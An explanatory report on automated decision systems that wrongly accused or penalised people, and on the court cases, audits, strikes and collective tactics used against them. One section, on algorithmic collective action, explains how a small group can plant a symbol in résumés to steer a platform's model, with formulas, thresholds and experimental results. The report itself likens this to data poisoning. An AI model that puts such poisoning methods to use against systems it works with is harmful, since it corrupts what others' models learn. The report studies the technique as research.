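Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period and wrongly flag them as having worked while claiming benefits. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit. The state later reviewed 22,427 fully automated findings and found about 93 per cent wrong. It refunded money, but the people accused also brought a due process claim for damages. Michigan's Supreme Court allowed the claim in 2022, and the state settled for $20 million.

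In Britain, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, largely on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Horizon showed money missing from their branches, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. Until 2000, prosecutors in England had to show that a computer was working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it was unless there is evidence that it was not, so defendants had to raise doubts about software whose error records the Post Office and Fujitsu held. A group of 555 claimants proved in the High Court in 2019 that bugs could cause false shortfalls, but most of their £57.75 million settlement went on legal and funding costs. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions together in 2024, after a television drama caused a public outcry.

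### Why correction took so long

Most victims did not know at first that others had the same problem. A Robodebt letter concerned one person's income, and a shortfall in Horizon appeared in one branch's accounts. The Post Office told some people that nobody else was having trouble with the system. Victims could easily conclude that they had made a mistake, and many repaid money they did not owe. The English students, by contrast, all received their grades on the same morning and could compare them immediately.

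The accused also had to prove that they had done nothing wrong, which often required records they no longer had or had never been able to see. This made the systems look more accurate than they were. If a person gives up because she cannot find a payslip from six years ago, officials can record the debt as valid. A low number of successful appeals is therefore poor evidence that the original decisions were right.

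When someone did fight back, an operator could end the challenge by conceding that one case. In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated the debt as zero, leaving the judge little to decide. It recalculated Amato's debt as well, but she could still claim interest on her seized refund, so her case continued. Pi and colleagues include this kind of strategic concession among six ways institutions resist challenges. Claimants can hardly be blamed for accepting, since they may badly need the money. A class action makes the tactic harder, because a payment to one person doesn't end the claims of the others.

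Officials could also ignore findings they disliked. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, advised that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her memo. The Australian government had similar advice from its own staff before Robodebt began. In both countries, the staff who understood the problem had no power to stop the system, and their advice was kept from the public.

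Class actions are hard to start early because lawyers need claimants who know they have been wronged and money to fund years of work. Murphy thought the Robodebt case could not have gone ahead unless Gordon Legal had agreed to be paid only if it won. Publishing tribunal decisions might have exposed the scheme sooner and more cheaply.

### Whether the reforms have held

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address these causes of delay. It recommended that the government publish important first-tier tribunal decisions on social security, bring them to the attention of senior officials, and place a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. It also said that agencies should explain automated decision processes in plain language, offer a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules. It recommended giving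 a separate body the power to audit such systems.

The government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The anti-corruption commission reported in 2026 that the changes to budget proposals and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman were in place. These changes address the two kinds of deception it had found, but nobody can know how well they work until an agency again wants to hide unfavourable legal advice.

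Progress on automated decisions appears slower. The inquiry asked the government only to "consider" a new legal framework and an auditing body. In March 2026 the MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law with binding rules on transparency, safeguards and oversight, a need she described as increasingly urgent (Chaney, 2026). Melbourne Law School's *Robodebt could happen again* quotes a legal researcher, Dr O'Brien, who warned that few legal safeguards existed. Centrelink answered only 23 per cent of calls in July and August 2023, just after the inquiry reported, so a right to dispute a debt could still be of little use to someone who needed help by telephone.

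In 2015, long before the damages case ended, Michigan stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings without staff involvement. In Britain, the legal presumption that computers work correctly remained in place after the convictions it had helped to produce were quashed. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it only in January 2025. The Dutch tax office stopped using its childcare risk model in 2020 but kept the two systems that the privacy regulator later told it to phase out.

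## Drivers and couriers against platform algorithms in court, 2019 to 2026

Ride-hailing companies, like benefit agencies, use software to look for fraud. A company that suspects a driver can lock him out of its app and end his income within minutes, and because he is usually not an employee, he cannot claim unfair dismissal. Since 2020, drivers have used the GDPR to make Uber and a smaller rival, Ola, explain such decisions. Courts have mostly agreed that the companies owe drivers an explanation, but these rulings have given drivers little influence over their pay.

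### What the apps decide

Uber's app chooses which driver to offer a trip, sets the pay for it, averages passengers' ratings and checks for signs of fraud. It can also block a driver's account, which Uber calls deactivation. Ola assigned its drivers a fraud probability score and an "earning profile".

Uber's matching system groups nearby requests and matches them as a batch, rather than always sending the nearest car. Suppose Ali is two minutes from one passenger and three from another, while Ben is three minutes from the first and nine from the second. If Ali goes to his nearest passenger and Ben takes the other, the passengers wait eleven minutes in total, but if the drivers swap, the total falls to six.

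The swap makes sense for passengers, but Ali cannot tell whether he missed the nearest trip because of it or because the app is penalising him. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which a London driver who was getting no offers wondered, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" Drivers who suspect they are penalised for rejecting trips may accept badly paid ones to be safe, whether or not they are right.

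### The first Amsterdam rulings

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled their data from the Netherlands. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) backed the drivers, as did Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests workers' data on their behalf.

In March 2021 the district court granted the drivers only part of what they wanted. It agreed with Uber that automated matching did not affect drivers significantly enough to count under Article 22, according to the law firm De Clercq. It also accepted that people, not software, had deactivated the drivers' accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had explained that its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and that two members of its risk team then had to agree on the final decision.

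Vice reported that Uber had to share the data it had used to suspend two drivers, including anonymised trip ratings, but did not have to pay damages. Ola lost on a more important point, because the court held, according to the ADCU, that the company's deductions from drivers' earnings were automated decisions.

According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the drivers' organisations complained that they had to show a decision was automated before they could demand information about it. Only the companies knew how they had made the decisions. American defendants face the same circular problem when they ask for a vendor's source code.

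Another Amsterdam ruling that year had seemed much more generous. It annulled several automated deactivations outright, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But it was a default judgment, given because Uber did not appear, so the court did not test Uber's account of its human review.

### The appeal judgments of 4 April 2023

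In three linked judgments, two against Uber and one against Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of the district court's reasoning. It granted most of the drivers' requests and rejected those of only one driver.

The drivers had to show that a decision was fully automated and that it affected them significantly. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the appeal court found that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud and deactivating them on suspicion of fraud all met this test. The district court had found that assigning rides had only a modest effect on drivers. Losing a single trip costs a driver little, but the app decides who gets every trip, so over a month it largely determines what a driver earns.

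The deactivation dispute was about human review. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. But nobody had spoken to the drivers before ending their work, and Uber could not point to a case in which the team had contacted a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation (WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the judgment). The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

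The district court had been satisfied because two employees had to agree, but the appeal court asked what those employees had actually done. Europe's privacy regulators say in their guidance that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Two people who see only the software's warning and always confirm it would fail that test. The ruling also made it easier for drivers to prove their case, because Uber now had to produce evidence that its review was real.

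Both companies argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection, but the court said this could not justify withholding everything. In a commentary on the judgments, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) explains that the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information. The judge in Houston had let SAS keep its formula secret as long as the school district did not use it to dismiss teachers. The Amsterdam court also let the companies keep their code secret, but made them explain the results.

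The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and how much weight each carried "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. To comply, a company might tell a driver that long detours and cancelled trips counted most towards his fraud score, and which of his trips had caused concern. It would not have to give the exact number of points for each detour. The companies also had to supply personal data in a form that software can read, so a PDF was not enough.

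Metikoš calls the outcome a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A company could therefore avoid explaining an algorithm by having a person make the final decision, even if that person relied heavily on the algorithm. Austria's privacy regulator had read the same article more broadly in 2020, and the EU's highest court has since interpreted what counts as an automated decision. The Amsterdam court's reading helps drivers by giving companies a reason to improve their human review, but a driver who loses his account after a genuine review may learn less about the software that first flagged him.

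### What the drivers received

Uber did not give the deactivated drivers the explanation the court had ordered. It sent more information about the human review that the judges had already dismissed, and argued again that the decisions had not been automated. On 5 October 2023 the district court held that Uber owed two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The sum would keep growing until Uber complied.

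ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* quotes the judge as writing that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid revealing its business model. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed both accounts. The penalties were large for a case about two drivers, but they punished Uber for disobeying a court order and did not compensate anyone for lost work. Other deactivated drivers received none of the money.

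Drivers in general gained more from the data itself. Worker Info Exchange has helped hundreds of them obtain their records, typically 40 to 45 files for each Uber driver. The files were hard to use. They lacked a number linking each payment to a trip, so Binns and colleagues had to match the two by timestamp. For about a year from February 2022, the files also omitted what passengers had paid.

Uber's app became less open in some ways even while drivers were winning in court. When Uber changed its British pricing in 2023, it removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports, and it has since banned drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Around the end of 2024, it began showing each driver the average cut it took for the week, but not its cut of each trip.

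### The French complaint and the €825 million fine

The clearest change to deactivation followed a complaint that began in France. Brahim Ben Ali, a driver from near Lille, repeatedly asked Uber for his data and says he received at most part of it. In 2019 he helped organise large protests with his union, and Uber then disconnected him without explanation. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* describes how he went to the French privacy regulator and then worked with PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers use their data rights.

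In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a complaint against Uber that came to cover 171 drivers. The Dutch regulator handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The regulator fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. In August 2026 it fined Uber another €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about the deactivations.

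The regulator found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, for example because they had taken unnecessary detours. It had also blocked drivers with low ratings, some permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, so the courts may still reduce or cancel the fine.

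Uber says the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which Uber describes as usually brief. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). But *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company as saying that it "no longer" did so, a difference that matters to drivers who lost their accounts before 2023.

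Uber says that under its current policies, people review suspensions and drivers can contest them. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of European privacy regulators, confirms that the violations have stopped. The Amsterdam judgments and the regulator's investigation overlapped, so it is hard to say which led Uber to change. None of the fine goes to the drivers, and PersonalData.IO is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

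### Deliveroo in Bologna and Foodinho

Italian couriers won an important case without obtaining the algorithm's code. Deliveroo, a food-delivery company, let its riders book shifts for the coming week on Mondays. Those with the best scores could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m. A rider's score fell if he missed a shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead, and also depended on how often he worked at the busiest times.

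In a hypothetical example, a rider books ten shifts and joins a strike during two of them. His attendance drops from 100 to 80 per cent, which moves him from the first group to the second. By 3 p.m. the first group has taken most of the Friday and Saturday evening shifts, so he earns less the following week because he went on strike.

Three unions from the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued Deliveroo under an anti-discrimination law, and on 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled in their favour. Deliveroo had treated all absences alike, whether a rider was on strike, ill or careless. The judge held that this was indirect discrimination because it put riders who exercised their right to strike at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo could have recorded the reasons for absences, and it already made exceptions for some accidents and technical faults. It had to pay the unions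 €50,000 and publish the ruling.

The unions did not have to name a rider who had lost shifts, just as the SyRI claimants did not need a person the system had flagged. They also avoided the argument about trade secrets because riders already knew the rule that harmed them. But Deliveroo had dropped the booking system the month before the ruling, so the case did not force it to withdraw a system it was still using.

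Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, used a similar score. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million because the company had not properly told riders how the score worked, had not ensured that it was accurate and fair, and gave them no way to have a person reconsider its results. The authority also ordered changes.

The regulator opened another investigation into Foodinho after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022. The company had sent him an automated message deactivating his account for breaking its terms. In November 2024 the regulator fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders and banned it from using facial recognition to check their identity. It again found problems with automated decisions and riders' ability to contest them, which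 it had ordered the company to fix three years earlier.

### Why disclosure has not raised pay

A driver who learns why Uber blocked him can dispute the accusation and may get his account back. Learning how Uber calculates fares gives him nothing comparable to dispute, and Uber could publish every factor and its weight and still pay him less the next month.

Until 2023, Uber paid its British drivers a fixed share of each fare, first 80 per cent and later 75, so they earned more when passengers were charged more. In February 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

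Binns and colleagues studied the effects using the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. They measured hourly pay in two ways. Uber counts time only from when a driver accepts a trip, while a British employment tribunal also counted the time he spends waiting for an offer. All of these figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs, and adjust for inflation:

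| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excluding waiting time (Uber's measure) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Including waiting time (the tribunal's measure) | £22.20 | £19.06 |

Pay fell by 3 per cent on Uber's measure and 14 per cent on the tribunal's, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

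Uber says that the percentage it keeps has hardly changed. The study's data partly support this, since Uber's average cut was still 25 per cent, although the median rose to 29. But Uber can keep more money even if its average cut stays the same. For example, if it keeps 10 per cent of a £10 trip and 40 per cent of a £40 trip, its average cut is 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 per cent. The study found that Uber did take a larger share of expensive trips. Before its other costs, Uber kept £11.70 for each hour a driver worked on a trip, up from £8.47, though inflation may account for some of the increase.

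The drivers had volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most of the 100,000 or so drivers in Britain. The number of drivers and the demand for trips also changed over the period, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay. Their claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay very badly, but one trained on 2017 trips did well, which suggests the models themselves were unstable.

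American figures point in a similar direction. *FairFare* (2025) collected 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found that passengers paid an average of $24.71, of which $7.44, or 30 per cent, went on fees. The sample has too few drivers to support firm conclusions about the whole country.

### The collective claim over automated pay

In 2026 a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange sued to stop Uber from setting pay and allocating trips automatically, which went beyond asking for explanations. The case, in Amsterdam, covers about 241,000 drivers in Britain and six EU countries. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, argues that both practices break the ban on fully automated decisions and that Uber had no right to train its algorithms on drivers' data. It asks the court to make Uber destroy that data and compensate drivers.

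Economists hired by the claimants estimated that 66.7 per cent of drivers in their British sample had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch sample, 48 per cent had lost income, by an average of €7,508. These estimates are preliminary, and the court has not tested them.

The drivers believe that Uber learns the lowest pay each of them will accept. Uber denies using a driver's past behaviour to set the price of a trip, and says that higher pay on unpopular trips benefits drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has spoken of targeting trips to drivers based on their behaviour. Choosing which trips to offer a driver is different from changing the pay for the same trip, but he also told investors that the aim was "the right trip at the right price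 to the right driver". Uber's internal records could show whether it uses drivers' past behaviour to set their pay, and the lawsuit may force it to disclose them.

Even a victory might not settle how much drivers are paid, because the GDPR regulates how a company reaches decisions about people and doesn't set a minimum wage. Uber could argue that it needs automated pricing to carry out its contracts, an exception that the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would make easier to use. If it lost that argument, it could return to a fixed rate per mile and choose a low one.

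### Employee status

The trade union federation FNV, one of the SyRI claimants, asked a Dutch court to treat Uber drivers as employees covered by the taxi industry's collective agreement, because employment law can set minimum pay. FNV won in 2021 but lost on appeal on 27 January 2026. According to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the drivers concerned were genuine entrepreneurs because they invested in their own cars, chose their hours, could refuse trips and carried financial risks. Many also worked for several platforms.

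Under the court's ruling, an Uber driver in different circumstances could still qualify as an employee, but he would have to prove it individually, which makes it much harder for a union to win for everyone at once. In Britain, James Farrar, who founded Worker Info Exchange, won a Supreme Court ruling in 2021 that Uber drivers are workers entitled to the minimum wage, but Uber still pays them only from the time they accept a trip. Neither ruling affects the drivers' data rights, because the GDPR also protects self-employed people.

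### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive addresses several weaknesses that the court cases exposed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and those who oversee the software must have the competence and authority to override it. The platform must give reasons and normally answer a request for review in writing within two weeks, as Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* explains. A blocked driver would no longer need years of litigation to establish a right to an answer.

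The duty to explain also covers decisions that software merely supports, which closes the gap that Metikoš criticised. Platforms must give workers' representatives information about their automated systems and involve them in evaluating the systems' effects at least every two years. Platforms may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or go on strike. Most of these protections also apply to self-employed people, so the January ruling does not remove them.

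The directive has weaker rules on pay. Platforms must explain automated pay decisions on request, but no person has to approve each fare. Governments must also create a legal presumption that someone whose work a platform directs and controls is an employee, unless the platform proves otherwise. This would shift the burden of proof from Dutch drivers, who now carry it, to the platforms, although a court could still find that a driver who uses his own car and several apps is an entrepreneur.

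EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government misses the deadline, a driver generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and must use the GDPR instead. The directive does not apply in Britain, where most of the drivers who brought the Amsterdam cases worked.

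## Workers acting together outside the courts: audits, refusals and strikes

The Amsterdam judgments made Uber and Ola explain some of their decisions but left both companies free to set drivers' pay. Other workers have put pressure on companies without going to court, by pooling records to show what an algorithm does, agreeing to turn down bad offers, and going on strike. These methods work only if the company needs something from the workers, and they have worked best where the company could not easily get it from someone else.

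### Turkopticon

Amazon Mechanical Turk was a website where employers offered small jobs, such as transcribing audio or labelling data for machine learning, often for a few cents each. An employer could refuse to pay for finished work and still keep it. Each refusal also lowered the worker's approval rating (the share of her tasks that employers had accepted), and a low rating shut her out of better jobs.

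Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, two graduate students, launched Turkopticon in 2009, a browser add-on that let workers on Amazon's platform review employers and read each other's reviews while choosing tasks. At its peak, 20,000 workers used it each month, according to Irani's history *Turkopticon* (2025). The reviews helped workers avoid employers who didn't pay, but in ten years Amazon did nothing about the causes of the harm the reviews described. Irani concluded that Amazon was benefiting from volunteers who protected workers from its platform. In 2019 she began handing the project over to the workers.

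A survey the next year showed that workers overwhelmingly wanted to stop mass rejections, in which an employer refuses a whole batch of work. A worker with 990 of 1,000 tasks accepted has a rating of 99 per cent. If one employer then rejects 80 more tasks in a day, her rating falls to 91.7 per cent. The organisers proposed counting only about 10 such rejections a day, which would leave her rating at 98 per cent. The limit would make little difference to someone with 100,000 completed tasks.

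A few thousand people signed a petition and Amazon met the organisers, but it had not changed the rule after three years. In 2022 an employer, AI Insights, rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks because of an error in its own code. Turkopticon's *On the AI insights Issue* records that a small group of workers had their rejections overturned more than 40 days later. Amazon eventually admitted that the rejections were unfair, but would not compensate workers for the lost pay or the damage to their ratings.

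The organisers had more success with individual problems, such as getting Amazon to reinstate accounts it had suspended by mistake. Speaking up could be risky. After one worker left bad reviews and complained to an employer's research ethics board, the employer found out her real name and threatened to report her to the authorities.

Turkopticon could direct workers away from a bad employer, but it gave them no comparable leverage over Amazon, which had many other workers to offer. In 2026 Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk on 30 September, according to a notice quoted by FlowingData. By then, Turkopticon's organisers had decided to support data workers on other platforms too.

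### The Shipt pay audit

Shipt, a grocery-delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its shoppers $5 an order plus 7.5 per cent of the bill. In early 2020 it began moving them to a secret formula that it said rewarded effort. Many shoppers thought their pay had fallen, but none could tell from a few bad weeks whether the formula was responsible.

Organisers spent many hours collecting screenshots of shoppers' pay records and typing the figures into a spreadsheet. Dan Calacci, a PhD student at MIT, then built a text-message service that read the screenshots automatically. Shoppers who sent screenshots could ask it for their average pay and tips. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the audit.

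For every order, they calculated what the old formula would have paid. If the actual payment was different, they assumed that Shipt had used the new formula. One shopper, for example, received $14.00 for an order worth $187.55. The old formula would have paid $5 plus $14.07, or $19.07, so the change cost that shopper $5.07. Comparing actual and expected pay for the same order avoids the problem that some shoppers take bigger orders than others. But the method needs a public formula to compare with, so it would not work if Shipt replaced one secret formula with another.

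The final sample contained 5,271 orders from 140 shoppers. Pay rose by an average of 57 cents an order, but about 41 per cent of the shoppers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10 per cent. The same people tended to lose week after week. The campaign's report, *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), pointed out that the losses should have been spread more evenly if the formula had merely made random mistakes in estimating effort.

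Shipt replied that some orders paid more and others less, but that average base pay had stayed consistent, according to Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*. The audit doesn't contradict this, but it shows that the average hid a large group of workers who lost pay, much as Ofqual's averages hid students whom the exam formula had held back.

The 41 per cent figure covers only the shoppers who took part and may not hold for all of Shipt's roughly 200,000 shoppers. Organisers recruited the participants, and people whose pay had fallen had more reason to send in their records. The audit also could not explain why some shoppers' pay fell and others' rose. Its estimate that 35 per cent of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips is even rougher, because it counted all the time between a shopper's first and last delivery of the day,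 including any breaks.

Shipt had finished introducing the formula by the time the campaign published its report in October 2020. Shoppers called a three-day stoppage that month and demanded the old formula back, but Calacci and Pentland record no concession from the company. The audit had shown that the grievance was real, but Shipt could keep operating as long as enough people accepted orders. One shopper would not give Gizmodo her surname because she feared reprisals, and another complained that Shipt had removed critics from its online groups.

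Two years later, no group of workers had used the tool without researchers' help. *Gig2Gether* (2025), a paper about a later data-sharing tool, adds that the Shipt service captured only pay, not workers' other problems, and that few tools of this kind fit into people's everyday work.

### Refusing low offers on DoorDash

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos delivered meals in Pennsylvania for DoorDash, which lets couriers decline offers. They noticed that when one of them declined a delivery, the app offered it to the other for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow and urged couriers to refuse anything below $7, more than twice DoorDash's minimum of $3, as BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. By April 2021 the group had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Drivers Game Algorithm to Increase Pay* (2021).

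Suppose an offer starts at $3 and rises by 50 cents after each refusal. Eight couriers in a row must decline it before it reaches $7. If 90 per cent of nearby couriers follow the campaign and the rest accept any offer, the chance of eight refusals is 43 per cent. If only half follow it, the chance is 0.4 per cent. The members' refusals still raise the price a little, but the extra money often goes to a courier who never refused anything.

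New couriers therefore weaken the campaign. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, said that DoorDash could use bonuses to attract new couriers who would not know about the strategy. Jalopnik's *DoorDash Drivers Game The App To Get Paid More* quotes her as saying that drivers who try to beat an algorithm are "always really disappointed in the end".

Members reported that pay was rising. But demand for deliveries had also surged during the pandemic, and DoorDash holds the records that might separate the effect of demand from that of the members' collective action. Couriers later told KQED, however, that base pay was as low as $2.

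DoorDash could also change what couriers knew when they decided whether to accept an order. Its app shows only part of a large tip in advance because, the company has said, many drivers would otherwise keep declining deliveries. In a Fortune (2023) opinion piece, a driver complained that DoorDash had blocked Para, an app that helped couriers see what a job would pay. Some couriers also suspected that a company scheme to raise acceptance rates was a response to the refusals, according to The Rideshare Guy's *DoorDash and Dashers Battling Over Low Paying Orders*. The campaign had leverage because DoorDash needed someone to accept each delivery, but the company had several ways to make acceptance more likely.

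### How a small group could steer a model

Platforms also need workers' data to train their models. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how many people would have to change their data together to alter what a model learns.

Imagine that a freelancing platform trains a model to recognise skills from résumés. A group of freelancers agrees to put an unusual symbol in their résumés and to list themselves as software developers. The group succeeds if the model learns to label any résumé with that symbol as a software developer's. The theory guarantees at least this much success:

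S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) ÷ α] × Δ × ξ − ε ÷ (1 − ε)

- S(α) is the probability that the model gives the chosen label to a random person's data once the symbol has been added.
- α (alpha) is the group's share of all the people in the data.
- ξ (xi) is an upper limit on the share of the original data that already contains the symbol.
- Δ (delta) measures how unlikely the chosen label was to begin with. It is the largest gap, among original data with the symbol, between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the chosen one. It cannot exceed 1.
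- ε (epsilon) measures how far the model falls short of the best possible one for the data the platform sees. For a perfect model it is 0.

With Δ at its worst value of 1 and ε at 0.01, the guarantee looks like this on a platform with 100,000 people:

| Group members (α) | Share of original data with the symbol (ξ) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 (0.5%) | 0.01% | 97% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 0.01% | 89% |
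| 500 (0.5%) | 0.1% | 79% |
| 500 (0.5%) | 1% | none |

In the first row, about 500 group members and only about 10 other people use the symbol, so the model learns its meaning almost entirely from the group. In the last row, roughly 1,000 others use it too. The strategy might still work, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

Workers often cannot change the label, because the platform or a customer assigns it. In that case, only members who already have the desired label add the symbol. The guarantee then also depends on p, the lowest probability, across all kinds of résumé, of having that label, and the middle term becomes [(1 − p) ÷ (p × α)] × ξ. If p is 10 per cent, the 97 per cent in the first row falls to 81 per cent.

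People who contest algorithms often want to remove an unfair influence, but teaching a model to ignore something can take a far larger group. Suppose a group wants a model's predictions not to depend on a sensitive trait, and knowing the trait changes the probability of a label by 1 percentage point on average. By a similar formula, the group may need to control up to 18 per cent of the data to guarantee 90 per cent success. Members would also have to change their labels and know a good deal about everyone else's data.

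Hardt and colleagues tested the symbol strategy on 29,783 real résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict up to ten IT skills. As the symbol, they inserted a rare dash every 20 words. When they could change both text and labels, they controlled the model's predictions by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed to alter about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1 to 5 per cent of all résumés. Even then, the model usually added the skill to its list but did not reliably rank it first.

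The researchers had trained the model themselves, so no company was trying to stop them and no workers had to coordinate. A real platform could delete unusual symbols before training. It might also treat the strategy as an attack, because the technique closely resembles data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading training examples. Hardt and colleagues argue that the aims differ because the workers are legitimately pursuing their own interests, but a platform may still suspend their accounts.

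Their paper also shows that a self-interested person will join the group only if its success exceeds c ÷ (1 − γ), where c is the cost of taking part and γ (gamma) is the share of the benefit that outsiders receive anyway. If the cost is 0.3 and outsiders get half the benefit, success must exceed 0.6. If outsiders get 80 per cent, it must exceed 1.5, which is impossible because success cannot be greater than 1. #DeclineNow had this problem because couriers who did not take part could still collect the higher offers.

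### Rival groups and missing field evidence

The 2023 theory covers only one group acting on a platform, but workers and customers may want different things. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes how groups can differ, for instance in their goals, available actions and ability to measure whether a tactic works. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the mathematics and finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how compatible their aims are. In the simplest case, if 300 freelancers use a symbol to mean "web developer" and 200 use the same symbol to mean "database administrator", a model that picks the most likely label will choose "web developer". If the groups used different symbols, both might succeed.

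Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that a group's success also depended heavily on the platform's training method. A company could therefore weaken a group by changing its algorithm, perhaps without knowing that the group existed. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies the effect of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can influence a model. A platform that adopts it to protect workers' privacy might also make their joint action harder.

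The theory has advanced faster than the evidence from working platforms. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) adds to the mathematics, but the work on gig platforms that it cites is a simulation. A convincing field test would need data on how many workers took part, whether the platform trained on their altered data, and how their pay compared with that of similar workers who did not join. Only the platform is likely to have all of this. Until someone runs such a test, the small thresholds in the résumé experiment are a poor guide to how many couriers would have to take part to raise their pay.

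### The Hollywood strikes and their AI terms

Hollywood's unions have won the clearest written limits on AI, and they have legal advantages that gig workers lack. American antitrust law treats independent contractors as separate businesses, so contractors who set prices together can be accused of price-fixing, as Irani notes. Film and television writers can bargain through a union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), whose contract covers the major studios. The guild can also discipline members who work during a strike, which reduces free riding.

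The writers struck from May to September 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer, and its output cannot count as the source material for a script. These rules were meant to stop a studio from giving a writer a chatbot's draft and paying the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios must tell writers if any material they give them came from AI, and cannot require writers to use AI. Writers may use it themselves if the studio agrees. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on existing scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they could not.

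Film and television actors in the union SAG-AFTRA struck from July to November 2023 and won rules requiring consent and payment for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Video game performers in the same union struck from July 2024 to June 2025 and won similar protections. They also gained the right to suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, which lets them stop a company from using their replicas to replace them.

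The writers kept their AI terms in the next negotiation without striking. The guild and the studios reached a four-year deal in April 2026 after three weeks of talks, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official*. WGA (2026) announced that 90.38 per cent of voting members had approved it. The one addition on AI listed in the WGA summary of the contract is that a studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial system that generates new material. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers.

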